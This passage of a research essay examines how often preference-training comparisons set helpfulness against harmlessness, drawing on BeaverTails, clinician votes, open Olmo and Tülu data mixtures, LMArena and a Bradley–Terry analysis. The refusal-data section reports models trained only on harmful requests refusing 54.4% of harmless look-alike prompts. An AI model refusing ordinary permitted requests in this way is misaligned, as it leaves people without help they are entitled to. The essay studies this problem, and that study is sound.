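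This may be too high, because the safety scorer's choices on neutral pairs may not be random. It was trained on BeaverTails, where the less harmful answer is often the less detailed one. If it also prefers less detailed answers to questions about gardening or code, it will score the fuller answer lower and disagree with the label, even though neither answer is dangerous.

Disagreement is highest when two reward models judge answers to dangerous prompts. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a model not yet trained for helpfulness or harmlessness wrote the answers, and reward models for the two traits ordered them differently in about 74% of pairs, on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's data. The rate with human labels was 54%. The increase is partly expected, since a reward model averages out many individual mistakes.

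But a reward model can also turn a tendency in its training data into a fixed rule, as Tanwar and Atanasova's small models did when they learned to favour either compliance or refusal almost everywhere. The same study found that humour and helpfulness scorers disagreed in 64% of pairs on BeaverTails and 62% on Anthropic's data. Being funny and being useful are unlikely to conflict that often. Some of the disagreement probably reflects features of style, such as length or tone, that only one of the scorers rewards.

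### Doctors who voted and rated

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies medical answers without using reward models. It uses a platform where clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians pick the better answer overall and rate both from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness, which here means avoiding dangerous recommendations.

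Clinicians chose the answer they had rated strictly less safe in 4.0% of the 5,162 votes with harmlessness ratings. They chose an answer rated no safer than the other in 46.0%, so the two answers had equal ratings in 42.0% and one was rated safer in the remaining 58.0%. If the votes had nothing to do with safety, the less safe answer would have won half of that 58.0%, or 29% of all votes, which is about seven times the actual 4.0%.

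| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Equal | Chosen answer rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude, more worryingly, that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. A large share of votes carry no positive information about safety, and models popular with clinicians can still make many harmful errors. This can be true even when few pairs are conflict pairs, because a model also learns nothing about safety from a pair with equal safety ratings, which isn't a conflict pair.

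The researchers also tested what best predicted the votes. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, where 1 is a perfect fit, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. The researchers take this as evidence that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But all the features combined scored only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two scores, so the groups must overlap heavily. Answers that clinicians found safer and more accurate also tended to strike them as clearer and more complete. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere barely helped predict the votes.

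The 4.0% misses some conflict pairs because clinicians cast one overall vote and didn't rate helpfulness as a single trait. When a more useful answer lost to a safer one, the pair looks like agreement and isn't counted. If clinicians let safety lose in half of all conflicts, the true share would be about 8%, and if they usually put safety first, it would be higher. The same clinician also gave both the vote and the ratings, and people may adjust their ratings to fit their vote, which would hide some conflicts.

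### What Hummer's conflict score measures

Some researchers measure conflict without counting pairs at all. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a score called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train a reward model on a whole dataset, then make one copy for each trait and train that copy further on the trait's own data. If a copy's accuracy falls on the other traits, the score goes up. Gains count as zero, and the drops are squared and averaged:

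ADC = average over i of [ Σ (min(change in accuracy on s, 0))² / (n − 1) ]

Here *i* is the trait that receives extra training, the sum runs over every other trait *s*, and *n* is the number of traits. Anthropic's data scored 85.04 and UltraFeedback 67.23. Hummer, a dataset that Wu and colleagues built from UltraFeedback to reduce the problem, scored 11.04 with their preferred training method. The square roots of these scores give typical drops of about 9, 8 and 3 percentage points.

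The score for unrelated traits depends on how much accuracy fluctuates by chance. If extra training changed accuracy on the other traits only at random, with a standard deviation of σ points, the average score would be σ²/2. A standard deviation of 5 points would give 12.5, slightly more than Hummer's score. Anthropic's score of 85 would require a standard deviation of 13 points, so its traits probably do interfere with each other.

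But interference during training is a tension between objectives, and as the carpet and shed example showed, a dataset can produce a lot of it with hardly any conflict pairs. Hummer assigns each pair to a single trait, the one on which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differ most, and harmlessness isn't among its six traits. The metric helps predict what happens when a developer specialises a reward model, but it can't be used to work out what share of pairs set one good trait against another.

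### When the noise comes from conflict

The calculation for BeaverTails counts disagreement between annotators as error, not real conflict. Someone who thinks conflicts are common can reply that annotators may disagree *because* the values conflict. Two careful annotators can agree that one answer is more useful and the other safer, and still choose differently.

*Safe RLHF* provides some evidence for this. Annotator agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the two were judged separately, but 61.65% when annotators gave one overall judgment. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and below 80% of the overall ones.

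Annotators agree about 68% of the time on the separate traits but 61.65% of the time on the overall judgment. Conflicts in about 34% of pairs would explain this drop if annotators agreed overall about 68% of the time on pairs without a conflict and split evenly on pairs with one, so that two of them agreed 50% of the time. If most annotators gave priority to the same trait, they would agree more often on conflict pairs, and it would take more such pairs to produce the same drop. But "which answer is better overall?" is a vaguer question than either of the separate ones, and vagueness alone could lower agreement.

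Most of the disagreement also remained when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. They disagreed on about 32% of these judgments, compared with 38% of overall judgments. Weighing helpfulness against safety can therefore explain at most about six percentage points of the disagreement. Some of the rest may reflect conflicts within a trait, since a helpful answer should be both complete and brief, but much of it is probably ordinary error and guesswork.

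In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) offer a theory of how conflict inside one person can look like noise. They model someone who has several priorities, each with its own authority, and must choose between two options. In one example, a runaway trolley will kill either the person's mother or a thousand strangers. The priority on family strongly favours saving the mother, while the priority on saving lives strongly favours saving the strangers. In another example, the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, and no priority favours either.

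The first choice corresponds to a conflict pair and the second to a pair that is neutral on every trait. People forced to choose may answer both at random, and their recorded answers will then be equally inconsistent. The standard Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish them either, since it reduces all the evidence to a single difference between scores. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forced choices sometimes led to large errors in what a learner inferred about a person's priorities. Letting people report that they couldn't decide made learning considerably faster, even when they didn't say whether they were torn or indifferent.

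This model uses simulated choices, so it can't show how often real annotators feel torn, but it does show why low agreement alone can't settle the dispute. Giving annotators separate buttons for "these are equally good" and "each is better in a different way" would help distinguish neutral pairs from conflicts.

Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that no single comparison can capture. For instance, a person may want a system to avoid placing its harms disproportionately on one group, which depends on the system's decisions across many cases. An assistant that refuses innocent questions about some ethnic groups more often than others violates this priority, though each refusal might look acceptable alone. Counting conflict pairs will miss clashes involving such priorities.

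### A range for each kind of prompt

The measurements differ in what they count, and their chance levels differ as well.

| Data | Who judged | What the researchers counted | Result | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Annotators, each judging both traits | Helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree | 53.8% | 50% |
| New answers to BeaverTails and Anthropic prompts | Two reward models | Scorers rank the answers in opposite orders | 74% | 50% |
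| HelpSteer, five traits | People who scored each trait | Any two labels disagree | 17.9% | 93.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Two reward models | Chosen answer loses on at least one trait | 60% | About 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback, 500 pairs | A safety scorer, compared with existing labels | Scorer prefers the rejected answer | 54.8% | 50% |
| Medical questions | Clinicians | Chosen answer rated strictly less safe | 4.0% | 29% |

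For dangerous prompts, any estimate from 15% to about 65% is defensible for the share of comparisons that set one good trait against another. The share is 15% if annotators mostly guessed on neutral pairs, and about 65% if they made mistakes equally often on all pairs. The 34% estimate from *Safe RLHF* falls within this range. The 74% estimate from reward models is probably too high, because it includes differences in style.

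This range applies only if annotators ignore harm when they judge helpfulness. The answers also came from weak models, and some were harmless only because the models failed to help. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a classifier on the harmless answers in BeaverTails, and it classified 19% of them as unhelpful. Nobody has counted conflicts in the same pairs under Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness, which excludes harmful assistance. The share would be lower, since in many of these pairs the more "helpful" answer is only better at assisting with a crime.

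For ordinary prompts, the evidence suggests that between about 4% and 18% of comparisons set one good trait against another. The lower figure is the share of clinicians' votes that went to a less safe answer, and the upper figure is the largest share of comparisons in which any two HelpSteer traits can conflict. In UltraFeedback, conflicts exceed agreements by between 1 and 18 points, which is compatible with this range but too uncertain to narrow it. HelpSteer2's 60% failure rate doesn't raise the estimate, because a harmlessness scorer unrelated to the labels would fail at least as often.

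## What red-teaming and refusal data add to a training mixture

We can't infer how common conflicts are in a model's training data from the share of conflict pairs in one dataset, because developers combine many datasets. Dangerous prompts, where conflicts may be common, could make up half of a mixture or hardly any of it. Most AI companies don't publish these proportions, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its own models.

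### Two open mixtures

After pretraining, the institute trains its models in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates one good answer to each prompt without comparing answers. The second is preference training with DPO. The third is reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests.

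*Tulu 3* (2024) documents this recipe for a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a newer version, with a Think model that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct model that answers directly. *Project Greenhouse* (October 2026), a paper on open models, lists no later release in the Olmo series. The percentages below come from adding up the published counts.

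| Model and stage | Examples | Safety | Mathematics, code and precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 939,344 | 11.8% | 53.9% |
| Tülu 3, preference pairs | 425,145 | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 4.0% | 87.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference pairs | 200,000 | 5.9% | 32.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | None | 79.6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 5.1% | 34.2% |
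| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference pairs | 259,922 | 10.3% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | None | 71.0% |

Precise instructions are requests with checkable conditions, such as a length of exactly three paragraphs. An arithmetic mistake or an extra paragraph rarely harms anyone, so most pairs in the last column should be neutral on harmlessness. The shares in the Tülu 3 preference row are approximate because the row combines the prompts for two model sizes, which used 271,409 and 334,302 pairs.

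Red-teaming comparisons made up 27% of Anthropic's 2022 data, far more than the safety share of either Olmo 3 model. Some developers use an even smaller share. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples for fine-tuning, alongside about 790,000 instruction-following examples and 822,000 conversations in which the model uses tools. The share can be much higher in small projects. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models, 29% of the 28,437 preference pairs belong to subsets labelled harmful.

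These shares limit how many conflicts the safety data can contribute. If 15% to 65% of pairs with dangerous prompts are conflict pairs, conflict pairs from the safety data would make up 1.5% to 7% of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs, 1% to 4% of the Think model's, and 4% to 19% of the Portuguese models'. The true figures could be lower, because many safety prompts only sound dangerous. These estimates leave out conflicts elsewhere in the mixture, such as in the real user conversations that Olmo 3 also draws on.

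In an older audit, *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi and colleagues classified the human values expressed in Anthropic's comparisons, in an OpenAI dataset of answers to factual questions and in a set of answers that GPT-4 had written for training smaller models. Values related to information, such as knowledge, dominated all three, while well-being and justice were among the rarest. This fits the idea that most training examples reward a better-informed answer. But counting how often each value appears doesn't rule out conflicts between them, because a very informative answer can still be harmful.

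### Building refusal data

Training a model only on harmful requests and refusals risks teaching it to refuse any request that contains alarming words. *XSTest* checks for this with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Developers now build training data the same way, pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless look-alikes with proper answers.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts and answers. It contains direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that resemble each kind. Models trained on the harmful requests alone refused 54.4% of the harmless look-alikes. When the training data also included look-alikes with proper answers, the refusal rate fell to 1.6%.

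Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 take their safety prompts from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. *WildGuard* (2024) describes WildGuardMix, which was built to train a moderation tool. Its 86,759 training items include harmful and harmless prompts, refusals and compliant answers. CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than danger. If a question rests on a false premise, for example, pointing this out is more honest and more helpful than answering as if the premise were true.

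The harmless examples have to match the harmful ones closely in form. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports that short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" were almost always paired with refusals in its safety data, so a model could have learned to refuse short requests. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite short prompts from WildGuardMix as harmless requests with the same structure. They also removed from their general training data every answer that opened with a refusal.

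For preference training, they sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model. If the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, they marked the refusal as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. They also got bad answers to harmless prompts easily, by using a special instruction that made the model refuse.

A good answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" is more helpful than a refusal and hurts nobody. If the question is "How do I kill my neighbour's python?", a refusal is safer than an answer. The BeaverTails rule would count the second pair of responses as a conflict, but annotators would have little doubt about which one an assistant should give.

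As in the carpet and shed example, the labels contradict each other only for a model that can't tell the harmful prompt from the harmless one. The drop from 54.4% to 1.6% suggests that models can learn much of this distinction from examples. But someone must first decide which prompts are harmful. The question about a fatal dose is hard to classify, and a dataset of clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts gives a model little practice with questions like it.

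### What the safety data costs

The Olmo 3 researchers tested each kind of fine-tuning data by adding up to 100,000 examples of it to a base set of 100,000. In an experiment on the earlier OLMo 2, adding safety data lowered the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 27.0. The coding score fell most, from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding data on following precise instructions lowered the coding score almost as much, to 14.6, though following instructions hardly conflicts with writing good code. It is therefore more likely that examples without code diluted the coding data than that harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness.

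In a similar experiment for the Think model, safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9 and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, from 19 to 33. The base set there came from a collection of mathematics, science and coding problems, so the safety data probably helped by giving the model some practice at ordinary conversation.

The preference stage is less reassuring. The table gives each model's average score on a set of safety tests before and after it.

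| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 |

Four of the six models became less safe by this measure while their conversational scores rose sharply. Tülu 3 8B, for example, went from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval. The two objectives were in tension in these mixtures, where safety prompts were a small minority.

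The labels may be partly responsible. For Tülu 3, the researchers sampled answers from four models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harm. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one. Suppose a refusal scores 2 on helpfulness and instruction-following and 5 on honesty and truthfulness, for an average of 3.5. A harmful answer that scores 5, 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.5 and would be chosen instead. GPT-4o may have marked harmful answers down anyway, but the scoring didn't require it to.

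### Choosing one answer to be better

For most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the researchers take the chosen answer from a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, without using a judge. On a set of benchmarks, the large model averages 83.2 and the small one 35.1. The large model's answer is therefore likely to be more accurate, clearer and more complete, so the same answer should be better on most desirable traits.

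*Olmo 3* reports that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the chosen answers. Training an early version of the Think model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same early version on the preference pairs raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9.

The researchers also made preference pairs with a GPT-4.1 judge, but at first these did no better than their older data. They suspected that the models writing the answers were all too strong, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Adding weaker models and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the ones from the large and small models raised it to 60.4.

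This kind of selection probably removes conflict pairs as a side effect. Two good answers with different strengths tend to have similar overall scores, so a developer looking for the largest gap will pass over them and choose a good answer and a bad one. The aim is to make the model more capable, and nobody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for honesty.

On harmful prompts, however, a better model doesn't always give a safer answer. If the large model complies with a disguised request and the small one fails to understand it, the harmful answer becomes the chosen one. *Olmo 3* describes filtering the Think model's chosen answers for irrelevant topics and for models that claim to be someone else's product, but not for safety.

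### Filtering out conflicts

Meta deliberately removed some conflicts. Its annotators chose the better of two answers and also recorded whether each was safe. *Llama 2* sorts the resulting safety data into three groups: a safe chosen answer with an unsafe alternative (18%), two safe answers (47%) and two unsafe ones (35%). Meta left out pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer if the annotator preferred the unsafe one, because it believed people would also find safer answers better.

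That reason assumes what a count of conflict pairs is meant to measure. The filter may have removed few pairs, since this combination made up only 0.3% and 1.8% of the two samples that Kumar and colleagues relabelled. But in the filtered data, the safe answer is preferred in every pair that has one safe and one unsafe answer. If an annotator preferred a refusal to detailed help with a crime, for example, the pair stays in the 18%, even though the BeaverTails rule would count it as a conflict.

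Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, filter for other traits. They use UltraFeedback, which scores the same four traits as Tülu 3's judge, and they describe their filter in two ways. Under the stricter description, they removed pairs whose chosen answer scored lower on any trait, along with incomplete and very long examples, which left about 36,000 of 55,000 pairs. Under the looser one, which gives counts from their code, they removed a pair only if the chosen answer was better on none of the four traits, which reduced 43,080 pairs to 37,663.

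If a pair's chosen answer scores two points higher on helpfulness but one point lower on honesty, the strict filter would remove the pair as a conflict, while the looser one would keep it as training data for helpfulness.

Another filter in Olmo 3 deals with a conflict between completeness and brevity. The large model's answers tended to be much longer than the small model's, and a model trained on them learned to be wordy. The researchers kept only conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This lowered some benchmark scores at first, but after reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pairs did better than one trained without the limit. The apparent trade-off between brevity and performance was partly a result of comparing the models before reinforcement learning.

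### Natural agreement or careful selection

If developers select for agreement, a high agreement rate in their data is weak evidence about the values. Kim and Lee provide two other kinds of evidence, although both come from filtered pairs.

They calculated how a model's parameters would have to change to improve its preferences on each of the four traits. The directions of change had an average similarity of +0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even the least similar pair, helpfulness and instruction-following, scored +0.39, so a small change could improve all four traits at once. At about 71% of the parameters they checked, improving at least one trait required a change in the opposite direction from the others. As in the HelpSteer calculation, the figure would be 87.5% if the four traits were unrelated.

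They also tested harmlessness, which they had never used as a training target. The table shows how often each model preferred the more harmless answer on two tests.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Kim and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HHH Alignment | 32.8% | 39.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's comparisons | 41.2% | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HHH Alignment | 41.4% | 48.6% | 56.9% |
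| Llama-3.1-8B | Anthropic's comparisons | 50.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

The large gains are on HHH Alignment, a small set of test questions. On Anthropic's comparisons, the results hardly changed, and ordinary DPO made the Llama model worse. Kim and Lee note that harmlessness is correlated with the trained traits in UltraFeedback, so some improvement is expected. The results suggest that training for other good traits needn't damage harmlessness, but they don't show that it reliably helps.

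### What visitors to LMArena prefer

A better test of natural agreement would use prompts and judgments that no developer had selected. LMArena comes close, because its visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed these votes and six other datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. They estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions.

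On LMArena, refusing had the largest effect of any difference the researchers found, reducing an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that refuses wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%. Some refusals deserve to lose because the request was harmless. But when the researchers read the strongest examples, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests and voters choosing unsafe answers instead. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and this effect remained after they excluded every pair with an explicit refusal.

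Anthropic's crowdworkers had the opposite preference. In their data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to identify the more harmful reply, while an LMArena visitor who asks for something toxic usually wants to get it. If a developer combines the two datasets, the same kind of answer will win in LMArena's comparisons and lose in Anthropic's, even if every annotator is consistent.

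*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits annotators reward, found no clear preference on LMArena for less harmful answers. This is compatible with Movva and colleagues' result, because most LMArena users don't ask for anything dangerous, and an average over all the votes can hide a strong preference in the few cases where an answer could cause harm.

Such cases do seem to be rare. Only 8.8% of the LMArena pairs contained an explicit refusal, and some of those refusals must have been unnecessary. The other conversations can still involve conflicts, as the votes on sexual content show, but a direct choice between refusing and complying is uncommon even when no developer chooses the prompts. Curation therefore can't be the only reason that conflicts are rare in general training data. It seems to have more influence on how conflicts are resolved when they do occur.

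Movva and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs that most clearly showed the preference against refusals. The pairs came from two releases of LMArena data, which contained about 240,000 votes before filtering. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained after the swap scored 46.2%, and its results on other abilities, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed about the same.

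The swap also changed the site's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who used the original ranking to compare models would partly have been rewarding willingness to answer toxic requests.

A preference against a good trait can reflect the trait's irrelevance to the question rather than a value conflict. In another dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. One person had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand.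 A reward model trained on such pairs might still learn to score answers about sustainability lower, even when the subject is relevant.

### Deciding before anyone compares answers

Developers can avoid many of these problems by specifying in advance what a good answer looks like. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA generated safety data by adding safety instructions to dangerous prompts, using several styles of refusal, and removing unsafe answers with a classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds an explicit policy for how the model should respond to sensitive requests. Human comparisons are also becoming less necessary. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents an eight-stage recipe that uses public and synthetic data and no newly commissioned human annotation. Whoever writes the policy or picks the data then chooses between values, rather than individual annotators.

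Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues tested at OpenAI, goes further by allowing options besides refusal and compliance. Its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so halving either score halves the reward. This still contains a trade-off, since an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.54, and so does an answer with the two scores reversed. But if the model finds an answer that scores 0.8 on both, it earns 0.64.

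A developer can also write down which considerations come first. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it is subject to firm limits set by the company and to human oversight. Within those limits, the model should normally treat a person's instructions as the best evidence of what they value.

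An order like this could make labels more consistent. For example, an LMArena voter's wish for toxic content would no longer count in favour of an answer that crossed one of the limits. But the order can't determine whether a particular request crosses them, so two annotators who accept the whole Model Spec could still disagree about the request for pyrotechnic specifications, because they can't tell from it who is asking.

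## Whether a small share of conflict pairs can decide what a model learns

Conflict pairs provide most of the information about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so they could matter a great deal even if they make up a small share of the data. How much they matter depends on how many there are, how the developer trains the model, and how the model tended to respond before that training.

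### A reward model with two weights

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

r = a · helpfulness + b · harmlessness

and the two answers in a pair always differ by one point on each trait. In an agreement pair, the better answer then leads by a + b. In a conflict pair, the more harmless answer leads by b − a. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. If they choose the better answer in a share P of agreement pairs and the more harmless answer in a share Q of conflict pairs, the best-fitting weights satisfy

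a + b = ln(P / (1 − P))

b − a = ln(Q / (1 − Q))

Agreement pairs therefore fix only the sum of the weights, and conflict pairs fix only the difference.

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 agreement pairs, in which annotators choose the better answer 95% of the time, and 1,000 conflict pairs, in which they choose the more harmless answer 80% of the time. The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness then add up to ln 19, or about 2.94, and the harmlessness weight is larger by ln 4, or about 1.39. The weights are therefore about 0.78 for helpfulness and 2.17 for harmlessness.

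Without the conflict pairs, any two weights that add up to 2.94 would fit equally well. A model with all its weight on helpfulness and a model with all its weight on harmlessness would make identical predictions for the 9,000 agreement pairs. On a conflict pair, the first model would give the more helpful answer a 95% chance of being preferred, while the second would give it a 5% chance.

Now suppose the dataset has only 10 conflict pairs, and annotators choose the harmless answer in eight of them. The best-fitting weights are the same as before, although the share of conflict pairs has fallen from 10% to about 0.1%. But the estimate is much less certain, because the standard error of b − a is 1/√(nQ(1 − Q)), where n is the number of conflict pairs.

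| Conflict pairs | Standard error of b − a | 95% range for how often annotators would choose the harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 77% to 82% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 71% to 87% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 46% to 95% |

With 10 pairs, the developer can't be sure that annotators usually put harmlessness first. There is an 11% chance that all ten choices favour the harmless answer. If that happens, the best-fitting difference is infinite and the result depends on when training stops.

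The formula doesn't include the number of agreement pairs, so adding a million of them wouldn't change the standard error. The number of conflict pairs therefore matters more than their share. By the earlier estimates, Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data contains roughly 4,000 to 17,000 conflict pairs from safety prompts. If annotators split 80 to 20 on them, the standard error would be between 0.02 and 0.04, a very precise estimate of a single trade-off.

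But a developer rarely wants a single trade-off. A request for a stranger's address and a question about a fatal dose call for different balances of help and caution. If there were 200 such kinds of request, 4,000 conflict pairs split evenly among them would leave 20 for each, with a standard error of about 0.56. So a dataset can have many conflict pairs overall but too few for some kinds of request.

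### What neutral pairs and unequal gaps add

Pairs that differ in only one quality also provide information about the weights. If two answers differ in helpfulness but are equally harmless, their scores differ by a alone. Suppose annotators choose the more helpful answer in 90% of such pairs. Then a = 2.20, and since the weights must add up to 2.94 to fit the agreement pairs, b = 0.75. The model can therefore learn a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without any conflict pairs.

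The model may learn the wrong priority between helpfulness and harmlessness. With those weights, it would predict that the harmless answer wins only 19% of conflicts, while the annotators in the example would choose it 80% of the time. The error arises because the Bradley–Terry formula uses how reliably people choose on a trait as a measure of how much they care about it. Annotators will almost always choose 43 as the answer to 17 + 26 because anyone can see that it's right, but this doesn't mean that they value correct sums above a stranger's safety.

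Agreement pairs with unequal gaps also carry some information. If one answer is slightly more helpful and far more harmless than the other, annotators' choices depend mostly on b. The gaps vary in real data, so a developer can shift the balance between the traits by choosing which agreement pairs to use.

### When training stops early

The calculation so far assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights, but a large neural network trained briefly may not reach them. Suppose both weights start at zero, so that the model gives every answer a 50% chance. In the dataset with 1,000 conflict pairs, the sum of the weights initially changes at a rate proportional to 9,000 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 4,050, and their difference at a rate proportional to 1,000 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 300, so the sum starts out changing 13.5 times as fast.

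If training takes small steps over the whole dataset, the difference has covered only about 13% of the distance by the time the sum has covered half. At that point the model gives the harmless answer a 55% chance in a conflict, well short of 80%. With 10 conflict pairs, the difference would hardly have moved. So the share does matter if the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, because rarer pairs produce fewer updates.

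The developer might not notice the problem. A model with the right sum but equal weights would match 95% of the agreement labels and half of the conflict labels, for an overall accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 93.5% for the fully trained model. If conflict pairs made up 0.1% of the data, the gap would be far too small to notice.

A neural network also has to learn to represent helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the two-weight model starts with both. When nearly every example rewards both traits, a single feature for "good answer" explains most of the data, so training does little to separate them. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that models already have something like this feature. Brief training could strengthen it while the trade-off between the traits still depends on the prior, meaning the model's preferences before it was trained on the comparisons.

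A developer could test which account is right by keeping the agreement pairs fixed, varying the number of conflict pairs from 10 to 10,000, and reversing the conflict labels in half of the runs. If the labels determine the outcome, models trained on opposite labels should make opposite choices on new conflicts, even if their base models differ. If the prior determines it, models with the same base should make similar choices whichever labels they received. Repeating the runs with more agreement pairs would show whether the share of conflict pairs matters separately from their number.

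The closest evidence that a small share of conflict pairs can decide what a model learns comes from Movva and colleagues, who swapped 1,000 refusal labels and sharply raised a reward model's safety score. A fairly small group of labels can therefore have a large effect. But those pairs were the clearest examples of the preference against refusals, and swapping the same number of ordinary conflict pairs would probably have had a smaller effect.

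### The same comparisons, different starting models

If the trade-off were uncertain only because conflict pairs are scarce, two models trained on identical data should still learn the same trade-off, because they would share the same sample, however unrepresentative. A lasting difference between them has to come from something other than the sample.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on different base models score value-laden words differently. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom", while models built on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love", relatively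 highly. The same contrast was present in the base models before any reward training.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Going over the same pairs again didn't remove it. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

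Few annotators have to choose between an answer favouring love and one favouring freedom, so 100,000 general comparisons may contain very little information about that choice. The result fits the view that training leaves rare trade-offs to the prior. But one-word answers are unlike the long ones in the training data, and the differences might be smaller for answers like those annotators compared.

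Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied complete assistants instead of reward models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models in stages and tracked their stances on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models imitated example answers. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

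Preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons usually changed much less, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. The researchers call the general effect minimal and attribute it to the comparisons, in which the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style and length and seldom took different stances.

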